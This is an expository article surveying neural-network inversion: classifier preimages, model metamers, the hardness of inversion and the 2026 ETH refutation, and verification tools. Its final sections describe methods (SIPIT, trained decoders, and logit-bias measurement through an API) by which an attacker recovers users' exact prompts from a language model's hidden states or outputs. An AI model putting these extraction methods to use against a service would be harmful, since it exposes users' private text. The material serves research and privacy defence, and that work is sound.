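An i-RevNet that keeps 150,528 numbers at every layer had an error rate of 26.7% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A standard ResNet of similar size had an error rate of 24.7%. A larger i-RevNet matched the ResNet, but it had 181 million parameters, about seven times as many. Running the first i-RevNet backwards reproduced ImageNet images with a relative error of about 3 in a million. *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (2019) describes a similar result for a 110-layer network on smaller images.

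A network can classify well without losing information before its final step. In i-RevNet, the input image can be recovered exactly from the last internal state. The network then averages that state over the positions in the image, applies a ReLU and reduces the result to 1,000 class scores, which are not enough on their own to determine the image.

The network also remains badly conditioned. For a typical photograph, the 1,000 largest singular values of the network's local linear approximation, fewer than 1% of the total, account for 80% of the sum of the squared singular values. The network would be hard to invert with a generic method, and only the special design of its blocks makes an accurate inverse possible. Even the exact inverse explains little about a decision, because it returns the original photograph without indicating which parts of it led to the class.

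### Changing the image while keeping the scores

An exact inverse makes it possible to examine what information a classifier ignores. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a variant without the final reduction. The network turns an image into a list of as many numbers as there are values in the image, uses the first 1,000 as class scores and ignores the rest. They called the remaining numbers nuisance variables, because in a good classifier these should contain only detail that is irrelevant to the class.

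They then combined the class scores from one image with the nuisance variables from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the one that had supplied the nuisance variables, but produced exactly the same class scores as the other. This worked for almost any pair of images on both MNIST and ImageNet, and for ImageNet all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same even though the image showed a different object.

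The classifier was reasonably accurate, with an error rate on ImageNet of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18 and 24.7% for ResNet50. Jacobsen and colleagues also checked that invertibility was not the cause by attacking ResNet152, an ordinary network. They used gradients to change one image until its scores approximately matched those of another, and found the same failure.

The results show that the scores contain only a small part of what a person would use to identify the object, and that the nuisance variables contain much of the rest. They don't imply that the classifier often mistakes one ordinary photograph for another, because the combinations are artificial. In real photographs, the scores and nuisance variables don't vary independently.

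Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to the standard training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the correct label. Once a few features are enough to label the training images, the objective does not push the network to use the others. In a test with artificial data, the network had to tell apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 10. It reached 100% accuracy, but they could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. To fix this, they proposed training a second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables, while training the main network to make that prediction fail. This pushes information about the label into the scores.

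More recent work builds networks that discard information but still have a generalised inverse. *Déjà-VAE*, a 2026 paper on image editing, describes such an inverse as selecting one of the inputs that share an output, rather than undoing the mapping. Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, split a layer's input into two parts. The layer drops one part and passes on the other, after scaling and shifting it by amounts that depend on the dropped part. To go backwards, a helper network proposes values for the dropped part, and simple arithmetic then gives the other part. Whatever values the helper proposes, running the result forward returns the chosen output exactly.

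The helper's proposals still strongly affect the image. Ehrlich and colleagues combined their inverse with a model trained to generate realistic faces, and reconstructed faces from 40 scores for attributes such as glasses and hats. On 100 test images, the reconstructions agreed with the originals on 92.3% of the attributes, though the faces could differ. When they replaced the helper's proposals with zeros, the scores still matched, but the images had drifting colours, blackouts or noise.

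They also compared their method on ImageNet with an older one that follows gradients towards the target scores. When an independent classifier was run on the images, the older method matched the target's top five classes better, with an overlap of about 71% against 49%. But its images often didn't depict the class at all, so a matching output is weak evidence that an image shows the right thing, even if another network's output also matches.

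### Matching activations that people cannot recognise

Matching a network's whole internal state constrains the input more than matching its class scores, so it might produce better images. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this with human participants in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In vision research, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to a person. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen layer of a network.

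To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a layer's activations for a photograph, then used gradients to adjust random noise until it produced matching activations. They accepted the result only if its activations were much closer to the photograph's than those of random pairs of training images were to each other, and if the network assigned it to the same class as the photograph. About 20 people per experiment then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, such as dog or chair.

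People recognised many metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance for the last layers in all ten standard vision networks tested. Many metamers from these last layers looked like noise, although the networks classified them as reliably as the original photographs. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results, and their late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

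Networks that had learned from unlabelled images failed in the same way, so training on labels was not the cause. Training networks to rely less on texture didn't help. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from late layers remained much less recognisable than photographs. Requiring the metamers to be smooth also helped, but less.

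Apart from the small mismatch, the original photograph belongs to the same preimage as its metamers, so the preimage contains at least one recognisable image. The experiment shows that a search without assumptions about natural images tends to end at an unrecognisable one. Feather and colleagues also found that one network's metamers were often unrecognisable to other networks, and that how well other networks recognised them predicted how well people did. Much of what a network treats as equivalent is therefore specific to that network and not required by the task.

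That suggests getting better images by requiring a match in several networks at once. An image then has to lie in all of their preimages, which excludes solutions that exploit the quirks of just one. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tried this with groups of three or four networks in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). Metamers from the late layers of single networks remained unrecognisable. With groups of convolutional networks, other classifiers recognised about 42% of the late metamers on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of vision transformers did worse. Adversarially trained ones gave natural-looking images that other classifiers often failed to recognise. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition mainly with classifiers, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for people.

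In a larger comparison, *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (November 2026), Ono, Yamashita and colleagues used 80 image classifiers from 15 architecture families to predict activity in two visual areas of the human brain. For each family, they generated images that left its predictions almost unchanged, 9,000 images in all, and then tested them on the other families. On their error scale, 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the average difference between predictions for two unrelated images. The error was 0.087 within the family that had generated an image, which is expected because the search aimed for a low error there, and 0.413 in other families. Since 0.413 is less than half the error for unrelated images, different architectures share some invariances, but an image that one family treats as equivalent to the original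 can produce clearly different predictions in another.

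## Why finding a matching input can be computationally hard

Some outputs have an enormous number of matching inputs, while others have very few or none. If a search finds no matching input, either none exists or the search missed one. Finding out which can take longer than any computer could run.

### The decision problem

Computer scientists study this difficulty by asking whether any input to a given network produces exactly a given target output. Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, call this problem exact inversion. In approximate inversion, the output only has to be within a chosen distance of the target. A method that always found a matching input when one existed would also show whether one exists, so finding an input is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one.

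If the answer to "Does a matching input exist?" is yes, anyone who has such an input can easily confirm the answer by running the input forward. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can confirm in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, remains open.

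*Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (Lei, Jalal and colleagues, 2019) showed that a single ReLU layer is easy to invert if the target gives the activation of every unit. A positive activation equals the unit's weighted sum, and an activation of 0 means that the sum was 0 or less. Together these conditions form a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The solutions form a convex set, meaning that every point on the line segment between two solutions is also a solution.

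With a second layer, the set of matching inputs may not have this convenient shape. In an example from the paper, two hidden units compute ReLU(a + 2b) and ReLU(3a + b), and the output is the first minus the second. Inputs of (−1, 1) give hidden activations of 1 and 0, and inputs of (1, 3) give 7 and 6, so the output is 1 both times. Halfway between them, (0, 2) gives 4 and 2, so the output is 2. The target no longer fixes the hidden activations, so a search must find both the input and which units were on. If we knew which units were on, the problem would be linear again. For networks without activation functions, this difficulty never arises, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reduces the question to a linear program.

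### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Lei and colleagues proved that inversion is NP-hard by building networks that encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause joins three variables with "or", and any of them may have a "not" in front. Solving the puzzle means deciding whether some choice of values makes every clause true.

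An input of +1 stands for true and −1 for false. One hidden unit represents the clause "a or b or not c", with weights of −1 for a, −1 for b and +1 for c, and a bias of −2. The clause is false only when a and b are false and c is true. All three weighted inputs are then +1, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 and the unit outputs 1. In the other seven cases, at least one weighted input is −1, so the sum is negative and ReLU outputs 0.

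| a | b | c | Weighted sum | Unit's output | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | fails |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | holds |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 0 | holds |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −5 | 0 | holds |

The network has one hidden unit for each clause in the 3-SAT puzzle, and the output unit adds them up, so the output is the number of clauses that fail. Finding an input that produces 0 therefore means finding values that satisfy the whole puzzle. Constructing the network takes little time, so a fast method for inverting networks would also be a fast method for 3-SAT, and therefore for every other problem in NP.

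Some targets have no matching input. The "nots" in a clause with three variables can be placed in eight ways. If a puzzle contains all eight resulting clauses, every choice of values fails exactly one of them, so the network always outputs 1. A computer can confirm this by trying all eight inputs, but a puzzle with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible inputs.

The construction depends on the inputs being +1 or −1. If any number were allowed, an input of all zeros would give every hidden unit a sum of −2, so the network would output 0 without the puzzle being solved. For real-valued inputs, Lei and colleagues used a four-layer network. Its first two layers force every value into the range from −1 to 1, and a second output adds up their absolute values. With n variables, the target is 0 for the first output and n for the second. The second output can reach n only if every value is exactly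 +1 or −1.

Even with one hidden layer, it can be hard to decide whether an output can reach some threshold, which is closer to asking for "at least 0.9 for 7". *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes an example built from ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), the small network that computes the absolute difference between two inputs. Suppose a group has to split into two teams, and some pairs of members are rivals. Each member gets an input between 0 and 1, and the network adds up the differences for all pairs of rivals. If 0 means one team and 1 the other, each pair contributes 1 when the split separates them and 0 when it doesn't. Values in between never beat the best split, so the network's largest output is the greatest number of rival pairs that any split can separate. Finding that number is an NP-hard problem called Max-Cut. For three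 people who are all rivals, the answer is 2, so no input makes that network output 3.

Finding even an approximate match can be hard. *MixCon* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on preventing attackers from recovering private data from a network's hidden activations, proves that no polynomial-time method can approximate the best match to within a constant factor for every network. The proof assumes that some NP problems have no fast randomised algorithm of a certain kind (NP ≠ RP).

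It can be just as hard to tell whether a network ever gives two different inputs the same output. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) takes any network f and builds a larger one that has one extra input, t, and copies f's input x to its output. For a given x, two different values of t give the same output exactly when f(x) is positive. Checking whether the larger network has such a pair of inputs is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether f can output a positive number.

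### Narrow networks with a single input

These constructions use at least one input for every variable, so a large puzzle needs a wide network. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied deep ReLU networks with only a few units per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. With one unit per layer, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether any input gives a chosen output, because the network's output either never falls or never rises as the input grows, and its graph has few straight pieces. The problem is NP-complete with four units per layer, and its complexity with two or three is still an open question.

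Bournez and colleagues fit a whole puzzle into one number by writing the number in base 4, with one digit per variable, 1 for true and 3 for false. If a is true and b is false, the input is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Binary digits wouldn't work because the first digit changes abruptly at 1/2, and a ReLU network's output can't jump. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between 1/2 and 3/4, where the network's value for the first digit can rise gradually from 1 to 3.

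The network reads the first digit, checks whether the variable it represents satisfies the current clause, and moves the digit to the end of the number. Once it has done this for every digit, the digits are back in their original order and the network moves on to the next clause. A second number records which clauses failed. In the paper's example, the clauses are "a or not b" and "not a or b". The input 7/16 fails the second clause and gives an output of 3/4, while 5/16, which makes both variables true, gives 0.

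Most numbers between 0 and 1 don't encode any choice of values, and one of them might produce a 0 by accident. Bournez and colleagues prevent this with a small subnetwork. After it has been applied n times, once per variable, its result is 0 only very close to the 2^n valid codes. Carrying that result through the rest of the network requires the fourth unit in each layer. If the input has to be a valid code, three units per layer are enough for NP-completeness, and only the width-2 case remains open.

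The number of inputs, layers or units per layer doesn't by itself determine whether a network is easy to invert. A network with one wide hidden layer can be hard to invert, and so can a very deep network with four units per layer, while a deep network without activation functions is easy. In the hard cases, there are a huge number of on-off patterns to search and no quick way to rule most of them out.

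These results all describe how the required computation grows with network size, so they don't show that any single network is hard to invert. Bournez and colleagues also say they don't intend their results as practical methods for large models.

### What the October 2026 refutation changed

If P and NP differ, NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method, but it doesn't determine how slow the best method must be. Researchers get specific figures from stronger assumptions. Under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), from 1999, there is some constant c above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on puzzles with n variables. The strong version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which each clause joins k variables. Under SETH, the time required approaches 2^n as k increases, which is roughly the time needed to try every choice of values.

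Duman Keles and Hegde extended the clause construction to k-SAT by changing the bias from −2 to −(k − 1). Assuming SETH, they concluded that exact inversion of a network with n inputs takes about 2^n steps in the worst case. They got the same bound for approximate inversion when distance is the sum of absolute differences. For straight-line distance, they assumed only ETH and got a weaker bound of 2^(cn) for some constant c. Li and colleagues also assumed ETH to derive an exponential bound on approximate inversion.

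Both hypotheses turned out to be false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof by one of its models in the preprint *The exponential time hypothesis is false*. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) lists Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT* in its references with the same date, and also includes an elementary refutation by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 raised to a power proportional to n log log n / √(log n), apart from a polynomial factor. That power grows slightly more slowly than n, so no constant c can satisfy ETH. The algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length, so it refutes SETH as well.

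The exponential lower bounds on inversion have therefore lost their support. The networks in Duman Keles and Hegde's proof for exact inversion encode k-SAT puzzles, and the new algorithm solves large enough puzzles faster than their bound allows. Other networks might still require 2^n steps because, as Fortnow points out, the consequences of a failed hypothesis can still be true.

The NP-hardness results still hold because they do not depend on ETH or SETH. They rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P and NP differ. Fortnow's November 2026 post on Computational Complexity, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, lists P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved.

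A slightly weaker bound may replace the old ones. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0. This would rule out 2^(n^0.99) steps, for example. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict the hypothesis. The paper doesn't discuss neural networks, but Lei and colleagues' two-layer construction turns a puzzle with n variables into a network with n inputs. If the hypothesis is true, no method can invert every such network in 2^(n^0.99) steps.

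The refutation doesn't supply a fast way to invert networks. The clause construction translates 3-SAT into inversion, but using a 3-SAT algorithm to invert a network requires translating inversion into 3-SAT without adding many variables. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's algorithm brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports a similar obstacle for problems whose solution must be a connected part of a graph. A natural translation needs about n log n variables, enough to cancel the gain. Translating a neural network would probably have the same drawback, since the 3-SAT puzzle would need variables for the network's intermediate sums as well as its inputs.

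The new algorithms are also useless at any practical size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, including any that fits in a computer's memory. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of Anthropic's type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, however they are tuned.

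### Hard in the worst case, often easy in practice

An NP-hardness proof shows only that some networks are hard to invert, and the networks that people train may not be among them. Lei and colleagues proved that if a ReLU network has random weights and each layer has at least 2.1 times as many units as the layer before, a polynomial-time method will very probably recover the exact input, whatever the depth. For a given input, about half the units in each layer have positive activations, so a layer that receives 1,000 numbers and has 2,100 units has about 1,050 of them. Each positive activation gives one linear equation in the layer's inputs, and 1,000 independent equations determine 1,000 unknowns. The method solves these equations to recover the layer's inputs, then does the same for the layer before.

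Sometimes the search fails because of the method used. Lei and colleagues tested random networks with 250 hidden units and 600 outputs. Their layer-by-layer method recovered the input every time when it had up to about 109 values. Gradient descent, which adjusts the input step by step to improve the match, failed every time with 60 or more. They also inverted a trained network that generates MNIST-style digits by expanding 20 numbers to 60 and then to 784 pixels. Gradient descent usually got stuck, while the layer-by-layer method recovered the 20 numbers fairly accurately most of the time.

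The guarantee applies to networks that expand at every layer, as image generators often do. A digit classifier shrinks its input, so its first layer gives too few equations to determine the input. Inversion is also easier with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant, typically 0.1, instead of replacing them with 0, so each activation comes from exactly one sum. A LeakyReLU network can be inverted layer by layer as long as none of its weight tables has a null space.

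Soltanalian tested mathematically whether hard networks rely on exact coincidences among their weights that training would never produce. The test added random noise to every weight and bias of a network with one hidden layer. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.0005, and the network's weights lay between −1 and 1. Even with this noise, no exact method can be fast on average for every starting network, unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms. In the proof, an adversary can still choose the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard.

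Finding a matching input has been quick for some trained networks but not others. Pattichis and colleagues quickly found matching images for two vision transformers, and for some language models, an algorithm can recover the prompt in time proportional to its length. A quick search is most likely to succeed when the preimage is large, as it is for "at least 0.9 for 7", but it can't prove that a preimage is empty.

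### Computing or bounding the whole preimage

Engineers sometimes need a guarantee, for example that no sticker on a traffic sign can change a classifier's answer. They can get this guarantee by computing the preimage, or a region that is certain to contain the preimage or lie inside it.

For a ReLU network, the preimage can in principle be described exactly. The network is linear within each on-off pattern, so the inputs that fit both the pattern and the target form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. The preimage is the union of these polyhedra over all patterns. Forets and Schilling (2023) note in *The inverse problem for neural networks* that such a union remains a union of polyhedra when an algorithm passes it through ReLU layers. But a large network can have far too many patterns to list, and *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* describes exact computation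 as intractable for high-dimensional inputs.

Approximate methods replace each ReLU with two straight lines, one never below its output and one never above it. Suppose we want all inputs a and b between 0 and 1 for which ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is at least 0.5. The true preimage is two triangles in opposite corners of a square, one where a exceeds b by at least 0.5 and one where b exceeds a by at least 0.5.

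Each unit's weighted sum s lies between −1 and 1, and over that range the unit's output is at most (s + 1)/2. Adding these upper lines for the two units gives 1 everywhere, so the outer bound is the entire square. Either s or 0 can serve as a lower line, since ReLU is never less than either. With s for the first unit and 0 for the second, the output is at least a − b. The inner bound is the triangle where a − b is at least 0.5, which is half of the true preimage.

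Splitting on a ReLU state improves both bounds. Only one unit is on in each half of the square, so the lines match the network there. Together, the two halves give both triangles exactly. A larger network needs many such splits, but the bounds are still valid if the splitting stops early.

INVPROP, which Kotha and colleagues published in 2023, computes only outer bounds and tightens them by dividing the input space into smaller regions. This works for a handful of inputs but scales badly, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would create 2^784 regions. PREMAP computes both inner and outer bounds, and can split a region by whether a ReLU is active or inactive instead of by input range. It uses random samples to estimate where the gap between the bound and the true preimage is largest, splits that region, and repeats until the bound covers a chosen share of the preimage.

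The original PREMAP could handle only fully connected networks of moderate size. In 2025, *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* introduced its successor, PREMAP2, which also works on convolutional networks. PREMAP2 was at least ten times faster than the original on control tasks. On the harder cases in which a patch hides part of an image, it finished within the time limit three times as often. Only the pixels inside the patch can vary in these image tests, so the problem is much easier than describing every image that the network would classify as a 7.

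Measuring the size of a preimage can be harder than deciding whether it is empty. Bournez and colleagues proved that counting the valid codes for which a network of width 3 outputs 0 is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. PREMAP2 estimates a preimage's size from random samples and can give a confidence interval.

Tools that only have to answer yes or no can attempt much larger networks. According to a report on the international verification competition, which Forets and Schilling reproduce in their slides, the 2022 benchmarks included networks with up to 140 million parameters. A tool that reported a violating input lost 100 points if it did not produce that input.

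## Recovering the exact prompt from a language model's internal states

Image classifiers give many inputs the same output, and finding even one input that produces a given output can be computationally hard. Language models seem to avoid both problems. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the mapping from prompts to last-token hidden states in a standard language model is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts lead to different hidden states. The paper also introduces SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states of a single layer.

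The proof covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. These models contain lossy steps such as normalisation, but their input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, unlike an image classifier's pixel values, which can vary continuously. There are therefore only finitely many prompts up to a given length. In Badger's terms, this is invertibility on a finite collection, but the collection now includes every prompt the model can accept.

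### Why two prompts almost never share a state

A toy model shows how the proof works. Its vocabulary is a, b and c, which stand for the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The hidden state at the first token is that token's number. The state at the second token is its own number plus w times the first token's number, where w is a weight. The prompt "ab" gives a last state of 2 + w, and "ca" gives 1 + 3w. These are equal only if w is 0.5. Only seven values of w give any two of the nine possible two-token prompts the same last state, so a w drawn at random from a continuous range has a probability of 0 of being one of them.

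For a real model, Nikolaou and colleagues take any two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of all the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in that set.

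One choice of weights that gives the two prompts different last states is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, suitable weights make the last state a copy of that token's embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up for it. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token into the last state. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that give at least one pair the same last state still has measure zero.

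This covers a model with random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that training almost surely doesn't move the weights into the exceptional set. A step of gradient descent is also a real-analytic function, from the old weights to the new ones. Outside a set of measure zero, it can stretch and bend the space of weights but can't flatten a region with volume into a set with zero volume. The probability of a collision is therefore still 0 after any finite number of steps.

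The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- The starting weights come from a continuous distribution.
- Training consists of gradient descent, on all the data or in batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Developers often use a variant called Adam instead.
- Every component of the model is real-analytic.

The last assumption excludes ReLU, whose graph has a corner. If the toy model's state were ReLU(w × token), every negative w would give 0 for all three tokens, so half of all weights would cause collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known language models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all use smooth, real-analytic activation functions. A collision is still easy to build on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

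### Testing real models for collisions

Even if two prompts have probability 0 of producing the same state, their states may still be too close to distinguish in practice. So Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and computer code through several models and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than about 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions. The table gives the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts.

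| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The closest pairs they inspected were nearly identical pieces of Python code, often differing only in blank lines at the end. In a further test, they added every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states and again found no collision.

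These tests cover a tiny fraction of all prompts, and the theorem applies to real numbers with unlimited precision, which computers don't have. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has hidden states of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. With 16 bits per number, a state can take 2^12,288 different values, but there are about 2^15,600 prompts of 1,000 tokens, so some prompts must share a state. Nearly all of these prompts are meaningless strings, so these collisions needn't affect ordinary text.

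Coarser rounding can cause collisions in practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding the weights is less harmful because it only replaces one set of weights with another, while rounding the activations merges nearby states. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, including one with 70 billion parameters.

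### How SIPIT recovers a prompt

SIPIT needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of the prompt, all from the same layer. It relies on each state depending only on the current token and the ones before it.

Suppose w is 0.4 in the toy model and the hidden prompt is "ab". The observed states are 1 and 2.4. In the first position, a, b and c would give 1, 2 and 3, so the first token must be a. SIPIT then tries each token after a. The prompts "aa", "ab" and "ac" give 1.4, 2.4 and 3.4 in the second position, so the second token is b.

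With a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V tests. For 20 tokens on GPT-2 Small, that is about a million, compared with roughly 10^94 possible prompts. SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which token to test next. It adjusts a list of numbers that stands in for the unknown token's embedding to bring the resulting state closer to the observed one, then tests real tokens with similar embeddings. The gradients affect only the order of the tests. SIPIT accepts a token only if running it forward reproduces the observed state within a small tolerance.

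Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on 90 meaningful sentences and 10 random sequences, each 20 tokens long. It recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took 3,890 seconds. An older gradient method for finding prompts, adapted for the comparison, took even longer and recovered none.

SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts in a test on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. This took an average of 112 seconds for Mistral and 549 for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large. SIPIT tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token for both models. It can tolerate errors in the observed states as long as each error is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

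In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), Słowikowski and Majewski repeated the recovery on GPT-2 Small with a different search. SIPIT tests real tokens throughout its search, whereas their method optimises the stand-in embedding first and then tests the nearest real tokens. With up to 1,000 optimisation steps and 2,000 candidates per position, their method recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Raising the limit to 2,000 steps increased this to about 84%, and also raising the number of candidates to 10,000 increased it to 97.5%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more thorough version of their method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

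Most failures were on very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close to many others, so a small error in the optimised embedding leads to the wrong token. The search was much more reliable at recovering names, digits and technical terms, which are often the most private parts of a text. Słowikowski and Majewski could also detect failures without knowing the original prompt. When they ran the recovered tokens forward, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for prompts with an error.

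Some services send hidden states between computers or store them for reuse. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules should treat these states as the user's text. To recover the text, an attacker would also need the model's weights, which are public for many models.

### When only the last state is available

The injectivity theorem implies that the last token's state alone identifies the prompt, but it doesn't provide a fast way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues left this problem open. In the toy model, someone who sees only the final state, 2.4, can't confirm the first token separately and may have to try all nine prompts.

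In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to translate a model's last-token state into input for a second language model, which then tried to reconstruct the original text. This method recovered roughly half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages. It preserved meaning better than exact wording, and it recovered a smaller share of the tokens in longer passages.

Badger trained decoders on the last states of a Llama model with about a billion parameters and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The decoders recovered about 35% of tokens from 16-token texts but only 5% to 6% from 512-token texts. Training a smaller transformer to predict the next token made almost no difference to recovery from 512-token texts, which was 5.0% with training and 4.7% without. Training the same kind of network to reproduce its input instead raised recovery to 33.5%. Badger argues that predicting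 the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training on that task does little to make the model store the rest in an accessible form.

These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that two states differ, perhaps by a very small amount. A trained decoder works only if the differences are large and regular enough to learn from examples.

Direct search also recovers fewer prompts as they get longer. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) introduced SODA, an algorithm that starts from the model's scores for every possible next token, which contain nearly the same information as the final hidden state. SODA treats each unknown token as a mixture of all tokens in the vocabulary and uses gradients to adjust the mixtures to match these scores. For GPT-2 Small, it recovered 99.9% of random one-token prompts, 93.7% of five-token prompts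 and 0.2% of ten-token prompts. On TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, it recovered 95.7% of story excerpts of one to ten tokens, compared with 79.5% of random prompts. Whenever the scores matched exactly, SODA had found the original prompt, as the theory would predict.

### Recovering a prompt from the output

People who use a language model through a company's website or programming interface normally can't see its hidden states. They may see the probabilities of possible next tokens, or only the text. In principle, the probabilities can be enough to recover the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the injectivity proof from hidden states to the full list of next-token probabilities, with the same caveat about limited precision.

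*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to recover prompts from a model's next-token probabilities. To test whether these probabilities retain information about earlier words, Morris and colleagues replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia text with a synonym. Further into the text, the probabilities of the most likely next tokens could become almost the same as in the original, but small differences remained among the unlikely tokens. They then trained a separate language model on more than two million prompts to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities. It exactly recovered 27% of unseen prompts for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 23% for the chat version.

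The method needs the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. An attacker can calculate these even if a service returns only text, as long as it lets users raise a token's score. The smallest increase that makes a token the model's top choice equals the gap between its score and the original top score. Measuring this gap for every token lets the attacker calculate all the probabilities.

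Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found that a small part of the list of next-token probabilities contains the same information as the whole list. A model computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the D numbers in its final hidden state. The logarithm of a token's probability is its score minus a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting one reference token's log probability from another token's removes this constant and leaves a weighted sum of the D numbers. With D suitable tokens, these differences contain the same information as the hidden state. Nazir and colleagues estimated that this would take about 4,600 probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, instead of 100,277.

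The saving let the method use the probabilities from many steps of the model's answer. Later steps may reveal parts of the prompt that the first step barely reflects. With 64 steps, the method recovered 51% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly. On programming prompts from a different collection, it recovered 60%, versus 17% for the best earlier method. The success rate depends heavily on the model and the prompts. It was about 33% for the newer Llama 3 Instruct, and 13% for Llama 2 Chat on conversational prompts.

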